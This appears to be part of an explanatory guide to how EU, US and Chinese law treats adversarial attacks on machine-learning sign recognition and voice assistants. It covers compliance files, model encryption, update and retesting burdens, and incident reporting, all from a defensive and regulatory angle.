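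Cars stay largely outside Article 15 even after 2028. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to vehicle law, and Article 15 is not one of them. Under the amending law, vehicle legislation is expected to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course", but there is no date. A carmaker designing a model for 2030 should plan for such a requirement, but doesn't have to meet one today.

Most voice products will also fall outside the high-risk group. The amended Act excludes AI used only for convenience or user assistance from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. An outside assessment needed only because of radio interference can no longer make a speaker high-risk. Speaker verification that only confirms the owner's identity is not a high-risk use of biometrics either.

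### Speakers, earbuds and other audio products

For audio products the more important law is the Cyber Resilience Act (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database). It covers almost anything with a data connection, including Bluetooth earbuds, and requires stricter assessment for smart home voice assistants, which it classes as "important" products. The Act excludes cars. Mondaq's *Exclusions and transitional scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that this exclusion also applies to a system delivered inside an approved vehicle, but not to the same system sold separately. A voice assistant built into a dashboard therefore comes under Regulation 155, while an add-on assistant from a shop comes under the Act.

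From December 2027 a manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act defines these as weaknesses that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". A speaker that accepts no files does not have an exploitable vulnerability under that definition if an adversarial sound works only as a file, but it probably does if a sound played from across the room can make the finished speaker unlock a door. The legal question, like the technical one, therefore depends on whether the attack works on the finished product. No court has yet tested this reading.

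The radio equipment rules apply until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, when a regulation published on EUR-Lex repeals them to avoid duplicate requirements. Since August 2025, they have required internet-connected radio products to protect networks and personal data and to support protection from fraud. BSI's *Radio Equipment Directive cybersecurity testing for radio products* links these requirements to the EN 18031 standards. A speaker can meet the requirements and still carry out a hidden voice command.

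### The United States and China

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety regulator's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The regulator can still require a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and this might apply to a car that speeds up at an altered sign. California requires connected devices to have reasonable security features but does not define what those are for machine learning models.

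China's mandatory standard GB 44495-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system and vehicle tests. The tests mainly cover external connections, communications, software updates and data. A companion standard, GB 44496-2024, covers software updates.

### What the rules leave open

The European texts use words such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "sufficient" where an engineer would want a perturbation budget, a maximum attack success rate and a number of test runs. Article 15 of the AI Act leaves it to the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulties of applying the article before these methods exist.

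Part of the problem predates the Act. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, found that aviation standards offered too little guidance to certify a learned component. Those standards require engineers to trace every line of code to a written requirement, but nobody can trace one weight among millions that way. Certification therefore has to rely more on test results, which makes the missing thresholds matter more.

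Under Regulation 155, each approval authority must upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a secure database, where other authorities can comment on them. Outsiders can't see these levels, so a buyer can't tell whether two approved cars met the same levels.

A manufacturer therefore has to set its own pass mark and justify it. It should set the mark before testing, because a team that has already seen its results will be tempted to put the mark just below them.

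### A compliance file for sign recognition

Regulation 155 requires documents on the vehicle's systems and their connections, the risks found, the defences and how they address those risks, the tests and their results, and the supply chain. The example below covers a car that displays speed limits and can pass them to cruise control. The test results are invented. Except in the last row, the feasibility ratings are for an attacker who copies a published method.

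| Threat | Feasibility | Harm | Defence | Test result | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape makes a 30 read as 80 | 1, high | Severe | Cruise control waits for the map, traffic or driver to confirm | Display wrong in 140 of 300 runs; car never sped up | Wrong number on the display |
| Poster that only the car reads as a 5 km/h sign | High | Major | Limit on deceleration; driver can override | Car slowed in 12 of 30 runs, always within the limit | Some unnecessary slowing |
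| Sticker hides a speed limit sign | 5, high | Moderate | Map supplies the usual limit | Limit missing in 2 of 30 runs | Missed temporary limits |
| Intruder alters the camera's video on the vehicle network | 25, very low | Severe | Authenticated messages | No altered frame accepted in 30 attempts | Reassess if anyone publishes a remote way in |

The file should also list the attacks the team left out and why. For example, the team could leave out a bag over the sign because the carmaker can't control that, and written instructions because they don't affect a detector that can output only fixed labels. Each result should be recorded with the versions of the model, the camera and the rest of the software, because a result for one version is weak evidence about another.

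The first row shows why test runs alone can't justify accepting a severe risk. With no failures in 300 runs, the true failure rate could still be 1%. If 1,000 cars with cruise control engaged pass the altered sign each day, up to ten might speed up. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 100 hours at two minutes each. But the rule that makes cruise control wait is ordinary code, so engineers can check every path through it. The file should present that check as the main evidence and the test runs as confirmation.

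An audio manufacturer needs a similar file under the Cyber Resilience Act, with a risk assessment, test reports and the reasons for its chosen support period.

### Protecting the stored model

An attacker who copies the model from a purchased device can mount a white-box attack instead of a black-box one. The Audio Engineering Society warned in a workshop announcement (AES, 2026) that people can extract or reverse engineer the models in car audio systems, especially with physical access. It added that development tools may expose a model before it reaches a car. Regulation 155 lists debug ports left over from development and the extraction of proprietary software among its threats.

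Encrypting the stored model stops someone from reading it directly off the memory chip. The processor decrypts the model with a key held in its own hardware. If software decryption takes 100 clock cycles per byte, a 120 MHz microcontroller needs about 33 ms to decrypt the 39 kB keyword spotter from the earlier examples. That delay is negligible if it happens once at start-up, but a chip without room to keep the decrypted copy would have to repeat the decryption every 20 ms, which is impossible. A hardware decryption unit that handles one byte per cycle needs only 0.3 ms.

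Secure start-up makes the chip check the manufacturer's digital signature before it runs any software. Otherwise an attacker could install a program that copies the model once it has been decrypted. The check typically adds a fraction of a second at power-up and no delay afterwards. It should also reject old signed versions with known flaws.

Protected execution keeps the decrypted model in an area that the device's other software can't read, so a flaw in a music app doesn't expose the model. The chip has to support this. The Cortex-M4 in the earlier timing table lacks TrustZone, Arm's version for microcontrollers, so the manufacturer would have to pick a newer processor. On larger chips, the graphics processor or AI accelerator is often outside the protected area, and running the model on the main processor instead could easily use up the time set aside for a defence.

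Even all three together only delay a capable attacker. A separate key for each device limits the damage if one key leaks, but every unit contains the same model, so the attacker has to break only one. Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model through its outputs. Huckelberry and colleagues needed no more than 3.4 hours of predictions to train a useful substitute. Hiding confidence scores and closing unused outputs slows this kind of copying.

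Encrypting the model in a product helps most when attackers can't get the model elsewhere. For an altered recording, keeping the weights secret raised the estimated rating from 9 points to 35. If a company builds its assistant on a public model, encrypting the product's copy hides almost nothing. Either way, the team should test its defence as if the attacker had the weights, and rely on secrecy only to delay an attack.

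### Updates and retesting

The two main European laws require very different lengths of support. Regulation 155 applies until the last vehicle of a type leaves the road. If a carmaker stops building a model in 2030 and some are still running in 2050, it has to keep monitoring threats to them for those 20 years. When a threat needs a response, the carmaker must deal with it within a "reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define.

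The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to support a product for at least five years, or for its expected period of use if that is shorter. Support must also cover longer expected use, so a speaker that people normally keep for eight years needs eight years of support. Earbuds whose batteries last three years may need only three. The manufacturer must state when support will end at the time it sells the product.

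Any model update can undo a defence, even an update meant only to recognise more signs. After each one, the tester has to compute fresh attacks on the new model as well as replay the old ones. The old attacks may fail just because the model's weights have changed, which doesn't show that the defence still works. For the file above, the three road tests take 360 runs, or 12 hours. Repeating them for four model updates a year over 15 years would take 720 hours, and the carmaker would have to keep a working car with each version of the hardware. The carmaker can save time by running attacks on files after every update and repeating the road tests only when the model, camera or sign memory changes.

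Retraining is also hard to reconcile with the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to separate security updates from new features where they can, because it changes the model's security and its other behaviour together. A plausibility rule or a limit on tools is ordinary code, so the manufacturer can test it in days and release it alone, without changing the model. These measures are therefore the better first response to a new attack. A carmaker must also tell the approval authority about any change that affects cybersecurity performance, and the authority may ask for new tests.

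### Monitoring and disclosure

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor their cars continually, including those already on the road, and to report to the authority at least once a year. The monitoring must respect drivers' privacy, particularly the need for their consent. The Cyber Resilience Act likewise requires products to record security-relevant activity, let users opt out of that recording, and collect no more data than necessary.

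Monitoring sign recognition takes very little data. A car can report that its reading of a sign disagreed with the map without sending an image, its route or its identity. Suppose 20 cars pass each of 10,000 unaltered signs, and each car has an independent 5% chance of disagreeing with the map. Five or more cars will disagree at about 26 of these signs, few enough for a person to review. In practice, errors cluster at signs that are hard to read or newly changed, so it helps to look for signs where the rate of disagreement has suddenly risen. An image would be enough to resolve most cases, but the carmaker should ask the driver before collecting one. A speaker can similarly report how often its liveness check rejected a command and keep the audio on the device.

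Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of the products it covers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*). They must send the first warning within 24 hours. The duty concerns malicious use without the owner's permission, so a researcher's test on their own speaker doesn't trigger it. Manufacturers will first learn of most adversarial attacks from such researchers, and from December 2027 the Act will also require every manufacturer to have a contact address and a disclosure policy.

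Manufacturers don't always accept these findings as security problems. Mobileye replied to McAfee that it did not consider the altered sign an attack. Because of the agreement behind the test by Wang, Xie and colleagues, their paper doesn't name the four cars, so owners can't find out whether theirs missed the stop sign. Researchers usually hold back details until a patch is ready, but here there may never be one, as with the older Teslas whose cameras owners couldn't upgrade. Without a patch, the manufacturer can still restrict what the model's output controls. For example, a last update before support for a speaker ends could remove its permission to unlock doors by voice.
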